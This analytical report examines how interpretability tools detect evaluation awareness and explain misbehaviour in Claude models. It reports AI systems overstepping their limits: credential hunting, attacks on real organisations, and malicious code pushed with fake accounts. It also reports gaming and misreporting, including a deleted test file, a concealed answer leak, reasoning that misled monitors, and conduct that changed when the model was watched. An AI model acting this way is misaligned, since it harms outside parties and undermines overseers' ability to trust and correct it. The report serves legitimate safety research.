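Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The Claude autoencoders reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8, so converting activations to English and back loses some of what they contain.

Both models start as copies of the model under study, but a fresh copy has not been trained on inputs where an activation replaces a word, so it writes nonsense. The team therefore first trained both on summaries of text snippets. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries and was instructed to identify what a language model "must be thinking about" at the end of each snippet. This training alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it introduces unknown biases, since the verbaliser first learns to describe activations from another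 model's guesses.

The two models could also have developed a private code, in which the description reads as ordinary English but carries the information in something other than the meaning of its words. To check, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning.

### What the readings of Opus 4.6 count

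In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model plays an assistant that learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmailing him, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But the verbaliser's description of the model's activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how common this was by taking 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and having the verbaliser describe each one. A grading model checked the descriptions for references to a test and counted the transcript as showing awareness if it found one in any of the 50. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. A separate grader looked for awareness in what the model wrote.

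They applied the method to seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. It flagged awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of the 16, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced it. The model voiced awareness in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail test. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from Anthropic's own use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

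The 5% cut-off is close to that background rate. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate for ordinary coding could be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% may be no different from normal use. Counting a transcript as aware when only one of its 50 descriptions is a hit also magnifies errors. If the verbaliser and grader produced a false hit on one description in 1,000, they would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts.

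The method also misses some awareness. On the blackmail test, it detected less awareness than the model voiced, partly because a sample of 50 tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss the relevant passage. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to a remark about being tested showed no sign of awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure to compare evaluations and conditions, and warn that a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

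Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked whether the readings changed when the model's belief about being tested should have changed. The readings were higher on evaluations than in real use, even when the real traffic included harmful requests and jailbreak attempts. Steering the model towards test awareness raised the readings on all six evaluations tested, and steering away from it lowered them. The readings also stayed level or fell on 11 evaluations after Claude rewrote the prompts to be more realistic, although several of those changes were within the noise.

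These checks show that the verbaliser responds to something related to testing, but they are weaker evidence that it detects a model's belief that it is being tested. The grader counted descriptions such as "Consistent with swebench task format" as aware, and a model can recognise a benchmark's style without concluding that it is currently being tested. The realistic rewrites also changed the style. For example, one turned a formal chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Šekrst and Geld's objection applies here too, most strongly to the capability benchmarks, where the verbaliser sometimes named the benchmark.

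An easier alternative is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the verbaliser because a model that rereads the whole conversation may notice clues it missed while answering, and because a deceptive model might lie. Their reasons are plausible, but they did not compare the two methods.

### Suppressing awareness in Opus 4.6

During the pre-release audit, Anthropic's researchers also steered Opus 4.6 away from test awareness. At every layer, they subtracted the activation for a matched control prompt from the activation for a prompt saying that the model was being tested. They then gradually increased the steering strength over nine alignment evaluations.

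On six of the nine tests, Opus 4.6 showed almost no awareness, voiced or unvoiced, even before steering, so its good behaviour under steering on those tests is poor evidence about the effect of awareness. On the other three, both kinds of awareness fell steadily as the steering grew stronger. Anthropic later described modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour in Mythos Preview as in line with its previous models.

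### Invented explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found two clues that help to identify details invented by verbalisers. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, and deleting a true claim from a description worsens the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though this second clue is too noisy to determine whether an individual claim is true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the descriptions became more informative.

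The researchers could measure reliability only for claims about the text, which they could check against the text. They had no such check for claims that the model suspects a test, which might be more or less reliable than claims about which king a passage mentions. They therefore look for outside confirmation before trusting a surprising description.

Some of this confirmation is strong. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language, and the descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the user's first language being, for example, Russian. The word "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before the user's message gave any plausible reason for it. This led Anthropic's researchers to search the training data, where they found faulty examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

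To check for awareness of grading, the researchers also asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt that showed a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, had the reconstructor convert both versions back to activations, and added the difference at a single token. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did. The edit didn't mention any odd number, so it probably changed how the model understood the reward. However, small changes to the prompt alter the model's answers, and the experiment appears not to work through Anthropic's public interface.

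### An auditing test with natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to an auditing agent in a version of Marks and colleagues' game. The target, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, was trained partly on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. To win, the agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to establish that the target had learned of these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just that it put chocolate in recipes.

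Agents with the autoencoder could win without access to the target's training data, which they could not reliably do with earlier tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it and found descriptions of it as an example of known reward-model biases. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. They contained a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the behaviours.

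The autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agent found. When the agent could search the early training data containing the invented documents, searching worked well by itself and the autoencoder added nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because the old rules ignored some good reports. However, this change could only help agents with tools for finding such evidence.

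The choice of layer also mattered. The successful autoencoder read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located the relevant feature. Descriptions from one trained two thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but never reward models. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder in the team's main evaluations also read a layer two thirds of the way through, so if a description shows no sign of test awareness, the information could be elsewhere in the model. In a new model, nobody knows in advance which layer to read. Karvonen and colleagues found that such tools did not help to explain behaviours nobody had planted, which is another reason for caution about the result.

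### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Mythos Preview measures unvoiced evaluation awareness turn by turn. The researchers took transcripts from automated behavioural audits and excluded those whose scenario itself mentioned evaluation or monitoring. For each turn in the remaining transcripts, they read the activation at the colon that introduces the model's reply, where the model often stores information about what it will write.

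Of these turns, 83.0% showed no sign of awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed awareness, mostly unvoiced. The 6.5% that Apollo quotes is apparently the unvoiced part of that 7.6%. Unvoiced awareness appeared in 28.7% of conversations, which is probably the source of the "29% of transcripts" in *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of such findings. A full investigation can include several conversations, and most investigations contained some awareness, in part because a few ended with the auditor openly discussing the test.

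These figures can all be true because longer text gives more chances to find unvoiced awareness. If each turn had an independent 6.5% chance of showing it, a five-turn conversation would have about a 29% chance of showing it at least once. A developer that reported only the rate per turn would seem to have a much smaller problem than one that reported the rate per conversation.

As a control, the researchers examined about 2,700 turns from 465 internal Claude Code transcripts. They found unvoiced awareness in seven turns (0.3%) and no voiced awareness, which makes a high general rate of false alarms unlikely. But most programming sessions contain nothing like a darknet marketplace or a threatened shutdown, and Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms might be more common in real conversations with higher stakes.

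The researchers also built a linear probe from matched prompts that did or did not describe the situation as a test. Its scores correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's. The researchers most trusted transcripts that both methods flagged. In one, the model worked as a shopping assistant for a darknet market and refused to help a user buy highly enriched uranium, citing nuclear proliferation. The verbaliser described a safety evaluation with an increasingly manipulative user. Agreement between the methods makes such cases more convincing, but because the correlation is weak overall, the 7.6% figure depends mostly on the verbaliser.

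If awareness of being evaluated were making the model behave better, the model should have behaved best in the scenarios that aroused the most suspicion. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores on those scenarios and on others. This is evidence that awareness was not improving the model's behavior, but only modest evidence, because the scenarios differ in many other ways.

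For a more direct test, the researchers suppressed three directions in an earlier version of the model. One contrasted an agent that recognises a test with one that doesn't, another contrasted monitored with unmonitored outputs, and the third contrasted an agent that behaves differently when watched with one that behaves the same. They steered at all layers, at about the highest strength that did not produce garbled text. As controls, they used vectors from unrelated sentence pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

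Suppressing each of the three made the model mention tests less and misbehave moderately more. It still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The largest increase was in cooperation with human misuse. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited.

Cooperation with misuse increased the most, but this increase is also the hardest to attribute to reduced awareness, because a direct effect of steering on refusal would show up most clearly there. Anthropic had defended its Sonnet 4.5 prompt pairs by saying that they did not mention good or bad behaviour. That defence is weaker for the third direction, which involves an agent that changes its behaviour when nobody is watching. Such behaviour is dishonest, so subtracting the direction could affect honesty directly. The small rise in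 deception is easier to interpret as a sign that the model was not concealing a strong tendency to deceive, provided that the steering removed most of its awareness.

Anthropic also found signs that Mythos Preview thought about grading during training without saying so. In one task, the model was not allowed to use macros. It used one anyway and set an unused variable stating that it had not. The verbaliser described this variable as a marker meant for an automated checker. In another task, the model deleted a test file that it was not allowed to modify, and the verbaliser's descriptions at about 10% of the tokens concerned how a grader would react. SAE features showed that the model represented the deletion as breaking a rule, but none of the features concerned a grader. Anthropic trusts the verbaliser here and suspects that the SAEs were too small to have learned a feature for this. It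 didn't test whether these thoughts influenced the model's actions.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the release decisions

Claude models released after April showed more evaluation awareness. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced it significantly more than earlier models, and found significant rates of it in Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, though those models did not always voice it. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. The article includes no rate or suppression result.

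Rates of voiced suspicion are hard to compare across models. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Mythos Preview voiced suspicion about 30% more often than Opus 4.6 in the behavioural audit. Anthropic attributed this mainly to Mythos Preview refusing more often and wording its refusals differently. The higher rate in Mythos 5.2 could have a similar cause.

Some indirect evidence also suggests that suspicion did not produce its good results. In the weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used forbidden credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%. If suspicion were the main reason for the low rate, the more suspicious model should have done clearly better. This assumes that the models also differed in suspicion inside the sandbox.

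Anthropic judged the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations to be low. Interpretability was one of several sources of evidence for that judgement, and the others do not depend on interpreting activations correctly. They include pre-release tests of the underlying model by the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design, according to Help Net Security. If a model behaves the same way in months of real internal work as it does in tests, that is also evidence about the effect of evaluation awareness, and it requires no steering.

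The blogger thezvi, who reviews each new system card, tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low. He says Anthropic reuses its argument from model to model, stating only what has changed. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic acknowledged that greater capabilities weakened several of its claims but held that its conclusions still had more than enough support. He worries that Anthropic could explain away each small change until the whole argument no longer holds. Rising test awareness could go unnoticed in the same way if each model is only slightly more suspicious of being tested than the last.

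The awareness results had a more visible effect on Anthropic's confidence and testing plans than on its release decisions. It released Sonnet 4.5 after finding that awareness explained part of the model's good behaviour. Anthropic argued that the evidence of safety still held, because it had seen no significant disagreements between the model's behaviour in training, evaluations and pilot use, and because many less obvious test scenarios had never aroused the model's suspicion. It proposed making its tests more realistic.

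Anthropic did withhold Mythos Preview from general release, but it did so because of the model's cybersecurity skills, and the company's safety policy did not require the restriction. When Anthropic later raised its estimate of misalignment risk, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it attributed the increase to incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

### How other developers approach the question

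Nanda's team at Google DeepMind cited Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet as an example of the practical interpretability it favours. In its published work on test awareness, OpenAI instead relies on text and behaviour, for example by editing o3's reasoning and building simulations from real conversations. These methods don't require a direction in the activations, so they avoid the risk of weakening a model's ethics by subtracting the wrong one.

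Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches would be most informative if applied to the same model. An evaluator could use steering to suppress test awareness in an artificial scenario, and separately rebuild the scenario from real traffic until the model no longer showed test awareness. If misbehaviour rose by a similar amount with both methods, the steering result would be hard to attribute to a damaged model or weakened refusals. If it rose only under steering, a side effect of the steering would be the most likely cause.

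## Explaining misbehaviour before release and after incidents

A test can show that a model went looking for passwords it had no right to use, but not whether the model saw this as wrong, as risky or as an ordinary way to finish the job. The right fix may depend on which it was. Anthropic has used interpretability tools to look for such explanations, first in training transcripts and later in records of real attacks on outside systems. The tools helped to find suspicious episodes but gave much weaker evidence about motives.

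### Choosing which training transcripts to read

A model in training produces far more text than anyone can read. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used SAE features to decide which transcripts deserved a closer look. An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts and used them to pick out features for a list of concepts, including reward hacking, deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. The researchers then sampled transcripts from post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and applied a simple rule for each feature c:

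flag the transcript if max(activity of c on any token) is in the top 1% of a calibration set

Because the rule uses the maximum, one short episode in a long transcript is enough to trigger it. The rule also flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each feature on the list, so Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. The researchers then read the most worrying of the remaining transcripts.

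In one episode, the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored, and found the grading criteria. A "strategic manipulation" feature was active during the search. In another, the model decided that its tools for a web browser task were inadequate and found a way to run commands outside them. Features for "snooping" and "security bypass" were active at the time. In both cases, the problem is visible in the transcript, so the features were needed only to draw attention to it.

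The interpretation of a third episode depends much more on the feature's label. The model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered this. Emptying the files was a valid solution, but Anthropic worried that rewarding the model for something it represents as morally wrong could teach it to ignore restrictions elsewhere. If the feature instead responds to any departure from instructions, the episode may be a harmless workaround.

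Anthropic fixed some of the training problems it found this way, but never used the features' activity as a training signal. Penalising that activity could have taught the model to stop activating the features without changing its behaviour. The system card describes a few episodes but doesn't report what share of flags proved useful, or whether a language model reading the same transcripts would have found them too.

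### Credential hunting, from transcript to intervention

Anthropic examined one case in more detail. A user had asked an early version of Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit a signed change. The model reported that it lacked the credentials to sign it, and the user replied that the model had done this before. The model then searched the system for credentials and finally tried to take them from a running program's memory.

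A feature for security risks and data leaks activated when the search reached sensitive parts of the system, and grew stronger as the search went on. Another, for "unsafe and risky code", peaked when the model proposed its most intrusive methods. The verbaliser's descriptions included the words "longshot" and "risky". Features for persisting after failure and trying another approach were also active. Anthropic speculates that the model's drive to satisfy the user outweighed its assessment of the risk. It found no clear evidence that the model knew its actions were wrong.

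The researchers then replayed the episode while steering along the "unsafe and risky code" feature. Both subtracting and adding the feature reduced the search for credentials. After subtraction the model went on with the task by ordinary means, while after addition it stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. If the feature simply drove the behaviour, adding it should have increased the search. *Section 4b*, a summary of the system card that reads values off its charts, reports that the rate of credential searching fell from roughly 0.9 to nearly zero.

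Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky act and a negative judgement of it, so weak steering may make the idea more prominent while strong steering triggers refusal. In some other settings, moderate steering did increase the bad behaviour before stronger steering suppressed it. Anthropic also cites as support that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. But the similarity of those three was only 0.13 on a scale from −1 to 1, so less than 2% of the feature's squared length lies along any one of them.

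The steering result matters even if this explanation is wrong. A feature that is active during a bad action may be making that action more or less likely, and an evaluator can't tell which from the reading alone. A developer who assumed this feature was the cause and trained the model to suppress it might remove part of what makes the model refuse.

### Emotion directions and destructive actions

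One experiment in the Mythos Preview card concerns emotions. Anthropic collected internal coding sessions in which Claude had taken a hard-to-reverse action without permission, such as deleting files. The researchers cut each session off just before the destructive action and had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue from there, with and without steering.

Emotion vectors come from the model's activations on stories about characters who feel a given emotion, and persona vectors come from its activations when it is prompted to act with different personalities. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or a "perfectionist", "cautious" or "analytical" personality had the opposite effect.

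According to *Section 4b*, the positive emotions raised the rate of destructive actions by about 4 percentage points, and the negative emotions and careful personalities lowered it by about 5 or 6 points. The chart compares adding a vector with subtracting it, so even the full change from subtracting to adding had a small effect.

Anthropic also looked at sessions without steering. Positive emotion vectors were more active just before a destructive action than just before the model paused to think in a similar session, and the negative and careful ones were less active. Because the results with and without steering agree, this finding is one of the better supported in the card. It may still be more about deliberation than emotion, since both experiments link these vectors to whether the model stops to think. Anthropic compares the pattern to rumination and a reduced sense of agency in unhappy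 people, but the experiments do not test that analogy.

The researchers had less success finding out how training produced the misbehaviour. Cheating on tasks and overeagerness increased most during post-training, while deception and destructive actions fell modestly. The researchers could not trace these changes to particular features, partly because the effect of steering along the same feature changed during training. In some cases they did better with a plain text search of the training data for key phrases from the bad behaviour, which found examples that had reinforced it.

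### OpenAI's persona feature

OpenAI had more success connecting training to a feature. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), its researchers studied models that give harmful answers on many subjects after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or incorrect advice. They looked for SAE features that had become more active after the fine-tuning. The one they called the "toxic persona" feature had the strongest influence on the misaligned answers.

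Steering along this feature could make an ordinary model give misaligned answers, and steering against it reduced such answers in a misaligned model. The feature's activity also helped predict which fine-tuned models would be misaligned. Calling it a "persona" is still an interpretation, because a direction that marks text as written by an immoral speaker could produce the same results without the model adopting a character. Developers don't need to settle this question to use the feature to check whether a batch of training data is doing harm. None of the three approaches in OpenAI's December 2026 account of how it measures alignment uses this feature.

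### What Mythos 5 believed during a real attack

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests that a setup error had left connected to the internet. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that this was a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that it believed this.

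Anthropic withdrew that conclusion in September, when it published a longer assessment and disclosed a fourth incident. It now thought that Mythos 5's reasoning had been biased towards carrying on, and that Anthropic's researchers had relied too heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

Most of the evidence for the new view came from text. The researchers showed each result the model had received during the attack to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the attack, the model had clearly made that judgement about the results of only 1% of its actions. Some of this gap may be reasonable, because the copies had not seen a prompt saying there was no internet access.

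Replaying the attack with edited evidence is more convincing. Adding stronger signs of a real system at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan increased how often it wrote that the target might be real, from about 11% of runs to 88%. The share of runs in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at around 45%. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when a line stated outright that the machine was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

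The model's answers to questions were also inconsistent. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of cases normally and in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7%.

The researchers then looked in the activations for doubts the model had not expressed. One tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word. It detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences, although the model had written no such words there. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions indicated that something was real in 44 (19%) of the 234 actions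 in which the model referred to a simulation.

The first comparison has a control, but the difference is small. The second has no matched control, and the examples are ambiguous. For example, when the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, the description mentioned a "real Stripe Checkout page". This could reflect a hidden belief or just what a language model naturally writes about a page that looks exactly like Stripe's.

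The same tool's descriptions suggested rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. Some referred to "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that such a description may only summarise what the model was writing, which was an argument that its environment was simulated. In Anthropic's view, the internal evidence weakly suggests that the model's statements did not fully reflect its beliefs, but is inconclusive on its own.

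In another of the incidents, an internal research model gave a similar signal in 10 of the 210 answers in which it said that it would not attack a real target but then carried on with the task. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This difference may be due to chance, because the model said no without carrying on in only 15 answers to this question. If those were the comparison group, a signal as rare as 10 in 210 would be absent from all 15 about half the time.

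Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Explaining this did not require similar investigation, because the model wrote openly that the company was real and seemed to assume that the exercise covered it. If so, evidence about permission should change its behaviour and evidence about reality should not. In replays, proof that the company was real barely changed the share of runs in which the model acted against it, from 69% to 67%. A banner forbidding access reduced the share to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

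Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. Events in July gave reason to question that trust. Mythos 5's reasoning had also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not. Replays avoid this problem because they measure actions, although bad behaviour earlier in the transcript may carry over into the replay.

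Anthropic found no single cause in training. However, training a version of Mythos 5 on more tasks that reward respecting limits reduced its biased reasoning to an average of 2.8 on a 10-point scale, compared with about 4.1 for the final model. Anthropic had removed early versions of such tasks before finishing the model, and now considers this a mistake.

### The UK AI Security Institute test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most serious run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts in a failed attempt to press the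 maintainer into accepting it.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI did not yet know when the model had understood that its actions were real. AISI then studied the question by rebuilding the test as a simulation and examining what the model did and wrote. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its human targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

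The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes one of the main experiments, in which researchers gave the model a summary of its work so far and repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall. The model's mistaken justifications also all erred in the same direction, since it never wrongly argued that a target was real.

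AISI calls this motivated reasoning, which would explain why the errors are one-sided, but a habit learned in training could also explain it. In its September assessment, Anthropic noted that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to conclude that a situation is simulated whenever they are unsure. An evaluator could distinguish between the two explanations with a task in which the model is allowed to proceed only if its target is real. A model with the habit would still tend to call the target simulated, whereas a model looking for a reason to proceed would tend to call it real.

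When Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Steering against test awareness during the replays would provide direct evidence on this question, if the researchers could rule out side effects on refusal.

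Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says in its reasoning that the situation is a simulation. This is sensible when nobody can establish what the model believed, because the verdict then depends less on that belief.

### What would support a claim about motive

The main objection to explanations based on features is that people supply the labels. The label "guilt" may fairly summarise the texts used to name a feature without describing what the feature does in a coding session. A researcher who already knows that the model misbehaved can also pick whichever of the features active at the time make the best story. *Section 4b* gives one of the Mythos Preview features the number 2,527,250, which indicates how wide the choice is.

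The Mythos Preview card describes two episodes in which similar features were active but Anthropic interpreted the model's behaviour differently. In the first, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script. The model agreed with the filter, then wrote the script so that the user could add the setting later. Features for secrecy and evasion were active, but the verbaliser's output described the model as regarding its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting round a check, not a belief that this was wrong. In the second, the file-permissions episode that Transformer reported, the verbaliser's output included "cleanup to avoid detection", and Anthropic described a cover-up. Both readings are plausible, but the features alone would not have been enough to distinguish the two cases.

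Three kinds of evidence would make a motive more credible. Changing the activation should change the behaviour in the way the explanation predicts. The explanation should also hold on cases that played no part in forming it, and a different method should lead to the same conclusion. The reported cases meet these standards to very different degrees:

| Claim | Intervention on activations | New cases | Another method |
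|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview felt guilty about emptying files | none reported | none reported | none reported |
| It saw its credential search as risky | steering changed the search in one transcript | none reported | the verbaliser agreed |
| Calm makes destructive actions more likely | steering had a small effect across many sessions | similar pattern in sessions without steering | none reported |
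| A "toxic persona" produces misaligned answers | steering worked in both directions | predicted which models were misaligned | comparison before and after fine-tuning |
| Mythos 5 doubted that it was in a simulation | none reported | similar but rare signals in another model | two internal tools and some follow-up answers |

Agreement between SAE features and a verbaliser is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods, because both read the same model's activations and may respond to the same suspicious words in a transcript. The Mythos Preview card has stronger evidence for its account of an answer leak. The model accidentally saw the answer to its task, used it without saying so, and widened its stated margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search that exposed the answer, but features for cheating and avoiding suspicion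 were active afterwards. The model had also written that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", which is evidence of its motive that doesn't depend on interpretability tools.

Prediction is the hardest standard to meet. Karvonen and colleagues found that internal tools did not help Claude predict which edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Before the incidents became public, Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions and that interpretability indicated the model was aware they were transgressive. The company still rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, and later acknowledged that its pre-release audit had not warned of misalignment this severe.

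Mythos 5's supposed doubts have not been tested by strengthening the representation of "this is real" and seeing whether the model stops. The replays suggest that it might not. When the model wrote that its target might be real, it went ahead about as often as before, so a fainter, unwritten doubt probably made little difference to its actions. Finding such a doubt would not explain the attack, though it would show that the model's account of itself was incomplete.

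## From research method to standard test: validation, cost and thresholds

Anthropic's researchers investigated the July incidents after they knew what the models had done, and they could choose tools and comparisons to suit each case. In a standard test, the testers settle the method before they see the model and apply it in the same way to every model. Such a test needs four things:

1. A fixed procedure, detailed enough that two teams testing the same model get the same result.
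2. Known error rates, covering both missed cases and false alarms. These have to include the person or agent who reads the tool's output, since auditors often fail to act on good evidence.
3. Comparability, so that a lower score on a new model means that the model has less of the property.
4. A threshold tied to a decision, such as repeating an evaluation or delaying a release.

Many black-box tests fall short of this too, especially on the fourth point. The four main interpretability tools compare with the requirements as follows:

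| Tool | Fixed procedure | Error rates | Comparability | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Simple recipe, but results depend heavily on the training texts and layer | Measured on open models; excellent for some lies, worse than guessing for others | Each model needs its own probe and calibration | Testers can fix the false-positive rate, but no agreed action follows |
| Steering | Simple recipe, but testers choose the strength and layers by hand | No direct equivalent; unrelated vectors reveal some side effects | Effects vary in size and direction between models | None |
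| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Repeatable with one trained dictionary, but retraining changes the features | Mostly unknown | Each model has its own dictionary, and features need not match | Cut-offs for choosing transcripts to read |
| Activation verbaliser | Testers can fix the sampling and grading rules | Measured for claims about a text, not for claims about a model's beliefs | Each model needs its own verbaliser | None |

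The probe is the interpretability method closest to being a standard test. It produces a number, takes little compute to run, and has an error rate that testers can measure wherever they have good labels.

### Comparing models and setting thresholds

Differences between detectors can look like differences between models. Suppose that a detector catches a share t of the transcripts in which a model recognises a test, and wrongly flags a share f of the others. If p is the true share of transcripts with awareness, then

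share flagged = t·p + f·(1 − p)

Take two models that each recognise the test in 10% of transcripts. The first model's detector catches 80% of these cases and the second's catches 40%, both with 1% false positives. The testers will report 8.9% for the first model and 4.9% for the second, although the models are equally aware. Anyone who knew t and f for each model could correct for this:

p = (share flagged − f) / (t − f)

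But measuring t and f takes labelled examples from each model, and researchers have no agreed way to label what a model believes.

To set a threshold, developers must also decide how they will use the measurement. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that its verbaliser found evaluation awareness on 26% of problems in the programming test SWE-bench Verified and in less than 1% of real conversations on Claude's website. The gap suggests that the programming problems look like tests to the model. There is no rule for whether a developer should then discard the benchmark score, adjust it or leave it alone. The right answer probably differs between capability and alignment evaluations, since a model that recognises a programming exercise may still do its best.

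For choosing which transcripts to read, a threshold is fairly easy to derive. Reading a transcript is worthwhile when

p > C / B

where p is the chance that the transcript contains something serious, C is the cost of reading it, and B is the value of finding the problem. If reading takes 10 minutes and a real discovery is worth 10 hours of work, the threshold is 10/600, or about 1.7%. A probe whose flags are right 8.7% of the time easily clears it. Delaying a release costs far more than reading a transcript, so the same probe score could justify a review and be nowhere near enough to stop a launch.

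Interpretability research can supply p, but B and C depend on what a developer or regulator is willing to risk. Similarly, Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the passing scores for their proposed tests of interpretability methods may have no theoretical basis, and that researchers will therefore have to calibrate them by experiment.

### The reliability of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and published negative results in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda, Engels and colleagues on the team, attributes part of their slow progress to how they measured it. The team had compared SAEs by how accurately each one rebuilt activations from a given number of active features. The accuracy improved, but nobody could tell what a smaller error would let a user do with the SAE.

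The team learned more from trying to use SAEs on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, because such features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. The prediction was mostly wrong. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. On evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, they did not beat steering vectors made from pairs of prompts.

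These results count most against using SAEs when the tester already knows what to look for. Nanda, Engels and colleagues still consider SAEs powerful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signs of whether a model knows facts about a person. The team gave SAEs a lower priority because it thought the field was putting more work into them than they justified.

A more basic problem for a standard test is that SAEs do not learn the same features every time they are trained. Training starts from random numbers set by a "seed". According to Barez and colleagues, when two SAEs of the same design are trained on the same data with different seeds, often fewer than half of their features match. Common features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare or context-specific ones vary substantially.

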